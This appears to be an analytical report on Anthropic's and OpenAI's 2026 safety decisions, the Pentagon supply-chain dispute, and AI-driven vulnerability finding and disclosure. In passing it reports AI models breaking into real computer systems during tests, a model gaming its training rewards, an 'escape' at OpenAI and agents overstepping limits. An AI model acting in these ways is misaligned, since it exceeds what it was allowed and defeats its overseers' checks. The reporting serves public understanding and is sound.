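Anthropic's models also broke into real computer systems during tests. In response, the company stopped outside organisations from testing the hacking abilities of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests. It paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed the tests and most of the training, though some high-risk training tasks were still waiting for manual review, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

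The pause in outside testing is hard to call a sacrifice. It prevented further accidents, but it meant that independent testers saw less of Anthropic's new models for a while, which cost the company little.

What Anthropic did before the July incidents is more informative because it was not yet under public pressure. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model started to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the tasks in that time. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

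Anthropic also had a commercial motive for this. Its models are its most valuable property, and it had concluded that well-funded attackers would find Mythos worth stealing. Tasks that reward cheating also produce worse models. But Anthropic gave something up by halting new features while it was growing very fast, and a company that cared only about the next quarter would probably have moved fewer people.

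The spring effort missed the tests that led to the incidents. One incident in April went unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic began to look through its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. U.S. Rep. Casar's office concluded in a letter that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic has also had less outside review of its incidents than OpenAI. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* notes that METR's review of OpenAI's incident was already public while Anthropic was still planning a review with METR.

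### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Talks about how the military could use Claude then failed because Anthropic would not give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in the same week that President Trump announced his order to federal agencies, so it was evidently more willing to lose a customer than to promise to slow down.

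On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, which meant contractors might have to stop using Claude in their work for his department. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In August a federal judge in California struck one down as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one.

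The courts reached different results mainly because the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. The first law covers sabotage by an adversary, while the second covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The appeals court found that the second law could apply even if Anthropic meant no harm. It relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)). The dissenting judge thought that the second law also required malicious intent.

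The ruling makes such a refusal more expensive for every developer. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out, the government can now use a law previously associated with hostile suppliers against an American company whose restrictions conflict with military needs. The court also treated Anthropic's training of Claude as part of the risk, so a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks could lose military business even if its contract doesn't mention them. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its challenge was still pending in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and the designation remained in force.

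So far the dispute has probably cost Anthropic little compared with its size. The $200 million contract was worth just over 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Losing contractors' business could cost more, and Nolan reports that the company warned investors of "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide. But its revenue rose by 145% in the quarter after the designation. The publicity may have helped, since Claude went to the top of Apple's American app store the weekend after Trump's order. However, Anthropic could not have counted on that when it refused. Trump was threatening it in public, and most companies that wanted only profit would have looked for a compromise.

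Anthropic's refusal didn't deprive the Pentagon of a frontier model. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The agreement allowed all lawful uses, though OpenAI said it ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. After criticism from the public and its own staff, OpenAI negotiated stronger wording on surveillance. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware work, resigned over the deal, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomy deserved more deliberation. Anthropic's refusal probably helped to improve the terms of OpenAI's agreement.

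### Slowing down alone or together

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too.

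Two weeks earlier Anthropic had distinguished two kinds of pacing. A company paces itself when it puts safety before speed in its own decisions, while industry-wide pacing means agreeing on rules that prevent a race to the bottom. Anthropic said industry-wide pacing required governments and companies to work together, and called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible.

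This distinction partly resolves the apparent conflict between Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company seems to offer to slow down only if the whole industry does, and Amodei's promise on the day of the listing. He promised that Anthropic would hold back its own models until it had "confidence that they are safe and will remain under human control", according to Hindustan Times. The company could keep this promise and still race if it became confident quickly enough. Anthropic does plan to move fast. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI (recursive self-improvement), and it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

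Anthropic decides for itself when it is confident, and it has been wrong before. It later admitted that its tests before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present" in the models that broke into real systems (Anthropic). A rule to wait for confidence would not have held those models back. The promise will be more useful if Anthropic's own evaluators can say publicly that they aren't confident, and if the company then waits.

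A company that offers to slow down if everyone else does gives up nothing while its rivals refuse, and if it is ahead, a slowdown could preserve its lead. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that fear disaster stop only if each expects the other to notice and follow, and a public offer with evaluators to verify it makes that easier. If Anthropic and its rivals all accept the evaluators, Anthropic will have done more for a common slowdown than by pausing alone for two weeks.

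### Regulation and political money

A company that says it cannot slow down alone should support laws that slow everyone. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes that weakened it, then said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill. A year later Anthropic endorsed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI preferred national rules, and in September 2026 it called for making them mandatory.

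Both positions fit the companies' interests fairly well. SB 53 required little of Anthropic that it wasn't already doing, and a national law could spare OpenAI from stricter state laws. The columnist Michael Hiltzik argues in the Los Angeles Times that the big AI companies' proposed system amounts to self-regulation. A company's support for a law limiting how fast it could develop AI would be much stronger evidence of its commitment to safety. Amodei's essay comes closest, but it is a proposal for coordination and not yet a bill.

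Their political spending shows a clearer difference. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had by then given $25 million of their own money to Leading the Future, a group that campaigns against strict state regulation of AI. Anthropic earns $20 million in less than three hours at its third-quarter rate, so the gift was small for the company, but it supported laws that would bind Anthropic too. The gift could also help Anthropic commercially if smaller rivals find those laws harder to meet.

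### Does belief in safety license ambition?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, explains Anthropic's conduct without assuming that anyone is insincere. AI developers have spent tens of billions of dollars on models that competitors soon copy and sell cheaply. To escape this, a developer must keep its models ahead and build direct relationships with users. Thompson therefore finds it quite understandable that Anthropic released Fable and fought the government's order. He thinks the company is unusual in how it justifies such decisions. In his view, Anthropic feels entitled to favour its business aggressively, and even to challenge the government, because it believes in its own commitment to safety.

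His argument fits the decision to drop the pledge well. If Anthropic believes the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead, any promise that might make it fall behind starts to look unsafe, and the same belief could justify almost any release.

A defender of Anthropic could reply that no decision would count as evidence against Thompson's theory if releasing a model shows that the company feels entitled to put its business first, and refusing the Pentagon's terms shows that it feels entitled to defy the government. A fair test would be a decision that brought Anthropic neither money nor influence. The freeze on new features in spring 2026 comes close, although it also protected the company's property. The defender could add that a company can want regulation and still object to an unexplained order.

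The reply is more convincing about Anthropic's limits on how customers use its models than about the company's speed. Anthropic has turned down business over how a customer wanted to use Claude. It has not yet delayed a model over safety concerns long enough to give a rival a lasting lead, and Thompson's theory predicts that it will avoid doing so.

### The decisions against the three standards

A mission can hold where it also pays, where it costs money, or where it could cost the company its place at the frontier.

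| Decision | Cost to the company | Commercial motive | Standard it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | None | Keeping up with rivals | None; it gives up a promise to meet the frontier standard |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 with safeguards | Some hacking-related uses, then weeks of lost access | Sales of a new model | Holds where it also pays |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | $200 million contract and some contractors' business | Reputation with customers and staff | Holds where it costs money |
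| Anthropic freezes training changes and most new features | About a month of changes and many new features | Protecting its models from theft | Probably holds where it costs money |
| Anthropic pauses outside tests and some training | Several weeks of higher-risk training | Avoiding further incidents | Holds where it also pays, perhaps where it costs money |
| OpenAI pauses training in August | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | Avoiding lawsuits and lost customers | Holds where it also pays, perhaps where it costs money |
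| OpenAI pauses training in September | 11 days | Avoiding another escape | Probably holds where it costs money |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned release | Customers' distrust of agents that overstep | Probably holds where it costs money |

No decision clearly meets the frontier standard. OpenAI's pauses come closest because it stopped without asking its rivals to do the same, but stopping for a few weeks was unlikely to make it lose its place at the frontier.

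Eight decisions by two companies over about eight months are a small sample, and they are not independent, since several followed from the same incidents in July. If OpenAI's models had not broken into Hugging Face, the company would have had less reason to pause and might look less careful. Most of the details come from the companies' own posts, which they wrote while customers, regulators and, in Anthropic's case, future shareholders were watching.

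Companies' safety records could be better or worse than they appear, because some decisions are never disclosed. A developer is likely to announce a pause but not a skipped test. It may also delay a model for safety without saying so, to avoid worrying investors. In August Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which is more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026). The company has no plans to release it. Withholding it could be the most expensive safety decision on record, or Model 2 may simply cost too much to run.

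## The business of finding and fixing software flaws

Anthropic has held back Mythos Preview more publicly than any of its other models, and has since built a security business around it. Fortune (2026) revealed the model's existence in March 2026. That month, Anthropic also accidentally published a draft announcement that described the model as far better at hacking than any other AI. On 7 April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let organisations that maintain widely used software find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

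Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access to the model. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Once the credits ran out, they would pay $25 for every million tokens the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. A token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than a word. A program with a million lines of code is very roughly ten million tokens, so reading it once would cost about $250, though a proper scan goes over the code many times.

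Withholding the model cost Anthropic about two months of general sales, until it released Fable 5 in June. The credits cost it less than a day's revenue at that quarter's rate, and partners would have to pay to continue afterwards. A wave of break-ins after a public release could also have done the company great damage. Anthropic probably kept to its mission in this decision at a modest financial cost.

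### What Anthropic sells and what it gives away

Anthropic released its first security tool for free in August 2025. The tool uses Claude to check each change to a piece of software for flaws, as The Decoder's *Anthropic releases open-source tool for AI security checks* reported. Claude Opus 4.6 later found more than 500 severe flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Fifteen days later, in February 2026, Anthropic turned that ability into a paid product called Claude Code Security, according to VentureBeat. At first Anthropic offered it to business customers as a limited preview and let open-source maintainers apply for free access. By early May Anthropic had renamed it Claude Security and put it in public beta.

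To use Claude Security, a customer selects a repository, where programmers store a program's code, and starts a scan. Claude reads the code and traces how data moves between its parts. It then lists the flaws it suspects, with ratings for each flaw's severity and its own confidence that the flaw is real, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*. It also proposes patches, which a person has to approve.

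Since August, Claude Security has run on Mythos-class models. Customers receive the model's findings but cannot give it instructions, which Anthropic considers much less risky than direct access (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)). A programmer could get a patch for the missing check in the clinics' appointment software, but could not ask for a program that steals the records. The product is meant for code that the customer owns, but an attacker could still copy open-source code into their own repository and get a list of its flaws. Selling only to companies with an enterprise contract makes such abuse easier to trace.

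By November 2026 Anthropic had several offers for defenders:

| Offer | Who can use it | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Security | Companies on Claude's Enterprise plan | Ordinary price per token |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists | $8 per million tokens read, $40 per million written |
| OSS Scanner | Open-source projects that Anthropic accepts | Free |
| Defender Advantage Fund | Organisations that help open-source maintainers | Free, as grants from $35 million in Claude credits |
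| Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | Firms that protect power grids, water systems and the like | Not stated |

OSS Scanner and the infrastructure programme are part of the Anthropic Cyber Mission, which the company launched on 8 October. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the infrastructure programme sends models and engineers to firms such as Accenture, CrowdStrike and Rockwell Automation, which find and fix flaws in their customers' systems. Anthropic did not say whether these firms get the models free or who pays for the computing.

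Most of what Anthropic gives away is use of its own models. It promised $135 million in credits through Glasswing and the new fund, and donated $4 million in cash to open-source organisations. Credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, and recipients can spend them only on Claude. They are useful to a project that needs its code scanned, but much less useful to one that needs somebody to read the results, because the project can't use them to pay a volunteer for that work.

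The price of a Mythos-class model has fallen by 68% since April, so defenders get more scanning for their money. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published what it earns from security work. Anthropic bills Claude Security as ordinary token use, so the revenue may not appear separately even in its own accounts. Claude Security could be a minor sideline, or it could mainly serve to attract companies that then use Claude for everything else.

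### OpenAI's and Google's tools

OpenAI announced a similar product, Aardvark, in October 2025. Aardvark first identifies what a program has to protect, then examines each change to the code, tries to trigger any suspected flaw in an isolated copy and proposes a patch. OpenAI said the tool found 92% of the known and deliberately planted flaws in tests on selected repositories. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the figure is a poor guide to how many flaws would remain in a customer's code. In March 2026 OpenAI renamed the tool Codex Security and opened it to paying ChatGPT customers, with the first month free.

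In May 2026 OpenAI also introduced a version of GPT-5.5 for security research, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Like Glasswing, OpenAI's Daybreak programme for defenders gives approved organisations models that refuse fewer hacking requests. OpenAI therefore combines restricted models with paid scanning, as Anthropic does, and has the same conflict of interest.

Google has worked on the problem for longer. Since 2016 it has run OSS-Fuzz, a free service that feeds open-source programs huge numbers of random inputs to make them crash. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Google's researchers were the first to use an AI model to find a previously unknown flaw, in 2024. CodeMender, a Google system that writes patches, had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. Google also sells security services, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $32 billion for the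 security company Wiz.

### From a model's suspicion to a published flaw

One of the flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, encryption software used in billions of devices. When a device connects to a bank, it checks a digital signature on the server's certificate to confirm that the server is genuine. Mythos Preview found a way to forge certificates that would pass this check. An attacker could have used them to put up a fake bank website that looked legitimate.

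Anthropic uses the term "candidate" for any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model has reported and nobody has checked. It normally passes the candidate to one of six outside security firms, which tries to reproduce the flaw, judges its severity and writes a report for the software's maintainers. If Anthropic has a possible patch, it includes the patch in the report and labels it as AI-generated. The maintainers then confirm the flaw, write or adapt a patch and release it. The wolfSSL flaw now has a patch and is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-5194.

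Outsiders can't see what Anthropic has found until the details are public, so Anthropic first publishes a hash of each finding. A hash is a string of characters calculated from the full description, and changing a single letter of the description would change the hash. When Anthropic later releases the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text is the same, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The company therefore can't rewrite a finding without being noticed, but the hash isn't evidence that the flaw was important.

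Anthropic now gives maintainers the usual 90 days before it publishes a flaw. For reports made from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens this to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the limit is seven days, which can be extended by seven more. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before releasing the full technical details.

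The shorter deadlines make sense if attackers' models will soon find the same flaws, because keeping a flaw secret would then protect users only briefly. They also put more pressure on volunteer maintainers. A maintainer who needs 60 days to fix a severe flaw can finish before publication under the present policy, but the new one would give her at most 44 days unless Anthropic makes an exception.

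### The patching record

On 22 May 2026 Anthropic began to publish running totals for its search of open-source software. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the first figures to a security mailing list the next day, so an outside record of them exists. The latest totals, from Anthropic (2026), are for 2 November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
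| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reports | 6.1% | 12.4% |

Maintainers had patched about an eighth of the reported flaws by November, but the rest aren't necessarily failures of the programme. Many of the reports were recent. Some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may not notice. Some reports describe flaws that someone else had already reported, or that the maintainers have good reason not to fix. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, usually because maintainers had asked for everything the model found, so some of them are probably wrong.

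Recent reports don't explain all of the gap. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, 967 of the 1,596 reports made by then would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of those must have been duplicates or mistakes, but many were probably real flaws that nobody had found the time to fix.

Maintainers evidently deal with the worst flaws first. By 22 May they had patched 75 (14%) of the roughly 530 reported flaws of high or critical severity, but only about 2% of the others. The record looks better, then, to someone concerned mainly with serious break-ins. The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% in May to 71% in November, which suggests that they were struggling to keep up even with reading them.

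Software companies that fix their own code are much faster than open-source maintainers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks of public beta, over twenty times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by then (Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026)). These companies employ people to write patches and don't have to go through coordinated disclosure. Selling repairs works best when customers already have the staff to make them.

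The number of patches is a better measure of protection than the number of flaws found, but it doesn't show how many users have installed the patches. Some manufacturers stop updating old devices, so a flaw that has been patched in wolfSSL can remain in those devices permanently.

Anthropic has also reported much larger numbers from Glasswing partners, who found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July. It thinks the real total is at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. These figures are harder to check because, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), they come from 33 reports by partners who classified their findings in different ways. A few very large software companies could account for most of the total, so multiplying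 it to cover the other partners is risky.

### How good the reports are

Maintainers had reason to distrust AI-written reports, because for years people have used chatbots to produce plausible reports of flaws that don't exist, often in the hope of a reward. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports another widely used encryption library, called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling". He found Anthropic's reports as good as those from people and sometimes better, even when nobody had checked them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*. He especially liked reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can run it to confirm at once that the flaw is real.

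Before launching OSS Scanner, Anthropic had security testers examine 97 high- and critical-severity findings that an early version had made in 48 projects. They judged that 85 met the company's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known flaws or other findings, and one was invalid. This is a strong result, but the sample was small and included only findings that the scanner rated as severe, and Anthropic ran the test and published the result itself.

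The model is less reliable at judging how severe a flaw is. By May, outside firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 were real flaws, but only 1,094 were in fact high or critical, so the model had rated nearly a third of the real flaws too high. A security expert can correct such a rating, but a company that buys a scan because it has no security experts will probably accept it.

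Even an accurate report takes up the recipient's time. CNCF's *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), a guide from a foundation that supports open-source projects, says maintainers may need hours or days to evaluate one report. At four hours each, the 3,225 unchecked reports would take about 12,900 hours, or more than six years of full-time work. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to write patches.

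OSS Scanner removes the human check on Anthropic's side. The company had found that its reviewers could not keep up, having confirmed only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 candidate flaws counted by early October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA* (2026). Projects now get the results sooner, but their maintainers have to sort the real flaws from the mistakes. The arrangement is fairer because projects have to apply, can pause the reports and face no fixed deadline for unchecked findings. Anthropic had received 116 applications by the launch.

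Anthropic and other AI companies fund a small part of the work they create for maintainers. In March 2026, according to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several other companies gave a combined $12.5 million to help maintainers handle the reports. That is a substantial sum for volunteers, but the AI companies decide how much scanning their models do, and nothing requires them to increase the grants when they increase it.

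### Does the seller profit from the danger?

Anthropic sells protection against a danger that it helps to create, and this conflict of interest was visible from the start. After Anthropic announced the 500 flaws in February, VentureBeat expected company boards to ask their security chiefs how to add this kind of scanning before attackers did, and Anthropic had a product ready to sell them. Inside Telecom's *Anthropic’s Pivots Mythos AI Strategy to Security Gatekeeping* objects to Glasswing because of this conflict, arguing that Anthropic used Mythos's dangerous abilities to create a market in which it sells safety.

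A company in this position has a reason to exaggerate, and some people suspected Anthropic of doing so in April, when it claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity flaws. Experts had by then manually reviewed only 198 of the model's reports. They agreed with its severity rating in 89% of cases, but the "thousands" were still an extrapolation from a small sample. In May, Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the 23,019 candidates.

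The claim of "thousands" has held up fairly well. By then there were 1,094 confirmed severe flaws in open-source software alone. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 as severe, and Anthropic estimated that nearly 3,900 of these would be confirmed on review. That estimate assumes that the unchecked flaws are like those reviewers chose to check first, but the unchecked ones may well be less serious. Even so, the claim was probably right, although Anthropic could not have known this with much confidence when it made the announcement.

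Anthropic's defenders can reply that the flaws already existed and that an attacker might have found them anyway. Mythos Preview found one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. But a flaw does no harm while nobody can find it, and AI developers have made such flaws easier to find.

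They can also reply, with good evidence, that rival models would soon have found the same flaws. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements that every frontier developer pursues, not from special training. CFR's *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point* cited reports in April that OpenAI was about six months behind. OpenAI's August warning about Astra suggests that the gap was no larger than that.

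If Anthropic had never built Mythos Preview, the danger would probably have arrived only a few months later. This reduces Anthropic's share of the blame, but every developer can defend itself the same way by pointing to its competitors. This defense is also weaker for a company that is ahead, as Anthropic was in April, than for one that is catching up.

The best defence of Glasswing is that early access gave defenders a head start. Attackers need to find only one usable flaw, while defenders have to find the flaw, write a patch and persuade users to install it. Anthropic let defenders start this slow work earlier by giving them Mythos Preview first, instead of releasing it to everyone on the same day. Mozilla's 271 fixes show that the head start helped some of them a lot.

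The delay helped open-source projects less. Four months passed between the launch of Glasswing and OpenAI's warning about Astra, only about a month longer than the 90 days allowed for fixing a single reported flaw. Maintainers had patched only 97 of the flaws Anthropic reported in the first six weeks. When it launched the Cyber Mission in October, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not yet reduced the risk enough. A longer delay would have helped maintainers more, but no developer could have arranged one alone once its rivals had similar models.

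Anthropic also tries to separate defenders from attackers by restricting what its models will do for each customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test of multistage hacking tasks in which the safeguards blocked Claude Opus 5.5 in all 50 attempts under ordinary customer settings. The model succeeded four times with the settings for approved defenders, and 34 times with those for organisations that test security by staging attacks. The test didn't measure how well the safeguards would hold up against someone determined to get around them.

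Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to everyone and Mythos 5.2 to vetted customers. The two are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. These restrictions let the company earn money from the dangerous version without giving it to everyone, and a company that wanted only profit might do the same. Anthropic's way of charging for the work affects how tempted it is to oversell, but buyers also depend on the company to tell them how dangerous the unrestricted models have become.

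### Who was left out

Giving some defenders a head start puts the others at a disadvantage until they catch up. CFR called Glasswing an elite and limited commercial group and noted that it left out OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival. The exclusion was also a security matter because hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's software, though OpenAI could soon search its own code with its own models.

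CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and as launch partners they had months to learn how to use the model before most of their competitors could. JPMorganChase also got access at launch, but most smaller banks did not. There was a reasonable case for choosing large companies, since they maintain software that many others rely on and can protect a dangerous model from theft, but this meant that the organisations already best able to defend themselves got help first.

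Anthropic has since widened access. In June it invited about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and it said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would give priority to infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. In October it merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals. Individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can now apply for access to do defensive work, but only organisations can get permission to stage attacks. Anthropic and the US government together review each applicant for the least restricted access, which covers systems such as power grids and payments between banks. A European grid operator may therefore need the US government's approval to test its own network with the best model.

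The weakest open-source projects are still largely excluded. Anthropic intends OSS Scanner for established projects whose maintainers can already keep up with reports of severe flaws and have time for more. Sending hundreds of reports to someone who can't read them would be pointless. But a widely used program with one exhausted volunteer needs help most, and an attacker with a similar model can search it for flaws even if it doesn't qualify for OSS Scanner.

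Most people who depend on software can't use any of these programmes. A clinic that runs appointment software neither owns the code nor knows how to fix it, so it has to wait for the maker to do so. It is best protected if the maker uses a good scanner and updates install automatically. The clinic benefits from Glasswing without taking part, as long as someone in the programme looks at the clinic's software.

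### Tools that write code and tools that check it

Anthropic and OpenAI also sell tools that write software, and flaws in that software give customers a reason to buy more scanning. When Claude Code Security came out, CyberScoop reported that Anthropic was counting on this demand and expected automated checks to overtake manual ones as "vibe coding" spread. In vibe coding, people describe what they want and let an AI write the code.

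AI-written code contains many flaws. In 2025 Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks, each of which could be solved safely or unsafely. In 45% of cases the code contained a well-known type of flaw. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. In BaxBench, a test that researchers at ETH Zurich helped to develop, models wrote the server side of web applications. The researchers could break into about half of the programs that worked correctly.

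SusVibes, a December 2025 study, tested AI agents on 200 tasks from real open-source projects. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 10.5%. The researchers chose tasks in which human programmers had once introduced a vulnerability, so the result shows that AI makes the same mistakes on difficult tasks, not that nine-tenths of its code is unsafe. Veracode's test is similarly limited because it did not measure how people would have done on the same tasks.

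Researchers at Georgia Tech trace published vulnerabilities to the person or AI tool that wrote the code. They attributed 35 of those published in March 2026 to AI tools, up from six in January. That is a very small share of the thousands published each month, but it is certainly an undercount, since many AI tools leave no mark on the code they write. The count could also have risen because people used AI more, even if its code became safer.

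Most of these results come from models several generations old, and newer ones may well write safer code. But a model that is good at finding flaws doesn't automatically avoid them when it writes code. To find a flaw, it searches the code for ways to break it, which takes time and tokens. When a user asks for a new booking page, the model usually just tries to make it work.

Writing and checking code with AI could still make software safer overall. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month and 10 of them contain a vulnerability. With an AI tool it makes 200 changes, and at the same rate 20 contain a vulnerability. A scanner that catches 60% of them leaves eight, fewer than before. But if 15% of the 200 changes are flawed, the scanner leaves 12, and the software is slightly less safe than it was before the team paid for the two products.

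A developer is unlikely to make its coding tool worse deliberately to sell repairs. Customers compare coding tools, and a reputation for dangerous code would lose the developer far more business than scanning could bring in. Neglect is a more realistic worry, because a customer notices immediately when code doesn't work but may not notice a missing security check until someone steals the data. Much of the harm then falls on the people whose data it was. A developer therefore has less reason to spend computing power on making the tool's code secure than on making it work.

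A coding tool could check its own work for severe flaws by default, before the customer sees it and at no extra charge. The developer would then bear the cost of the tool's mistakes and gain from preventing them. Anthropic's free program from August 2025 comes close because it reviews changes before the team accepts them, but each team has to install it and pay for the tokens. Companies also pay the ordinary token price when they use Claude Security to check code that Claude wrote.

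## Theory and experiments on sellers who both diagnose and repair

A company that buys a scan of its software relies on the seller to find out what is wrong, judge how urgent it is and often propose the repair. Patients and car owners are in the same position. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, call something a credence good if the seller knows more than the buyer about the quality the buyer needs. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973. Economists had already distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can inspect before she pays, from experience goods, such as wine, which she can judge after drinking it. After buying a credence good, such as a car repair, she may know that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new gearbox.

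*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes three ways a dishonest mechanic can cheat a customer. He can replace parts that still work (overtreatment), do too little to fix the fault (undertreatment), or bill for a new filter he never fitted (overcharging).

### What a software owner can check

Overcharging for patches is the easiest of the three to detect. If the maker of the clinics' appointment software pays for a patch that adds the missing check on patients' records, it can look at the changed code and see that the seller did the work. A bill for tokens is harder to check because the seller counts the tokens.

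The maker can detect only some undertreatment. It can log in as one patient, ask for another patient's record and confirm that the software now blocks the request. But this test won't reveal a different page that lets patients download records without the same check, or any flaws that the scan missed.

Overtreatment is the hardest to detect. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, but not that an attacker would ever use it or that the maker should fix it immediately. Mythos Preview's exaggerated severity ratings were presumably unintentional, but a buyer without security experts could not have told them from a sales tactic.

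A car owner finds out within days whether a repaired car starts, but a software maker that suffers no break-in can't tell from that whether the repair was good or attackers haven't tried. The maker can, however, easily get a second opinion by giving copies of its code to two companies to scan on the same day. This helps less if both companies' models overlook the same kinds of flaw.

### A laboratory market for repairs

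Dulleck and colleagues tested what keeps such sellers honest in an experiment in which 936 students played buyers and sellers for real money. Half of the buyers' problems needed a large repair, which cost the seller 6 points, and the other half a small one, which cost 2. A sufficient repair was worth 10 points to the buyer, and an insufficient one was worth nothing. The seller set a price for each repair, and the buyer decided whether to trade before either of them knew which repair the buyer needed. The seller then learned what the problem was, but the buyer did not. If they didn't trade, each got 1.6 points.

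In theory, nobody trades in this market without rules. A seller who cares only about money will always do the small repair and charge for the large one. The buyer then has an even chance of a repair that works, which is worth 5 points to him on average, so he will pay at most 3 (prices were whole numbers). The seller would then earn a profit of 1, less than she gets by not trading.

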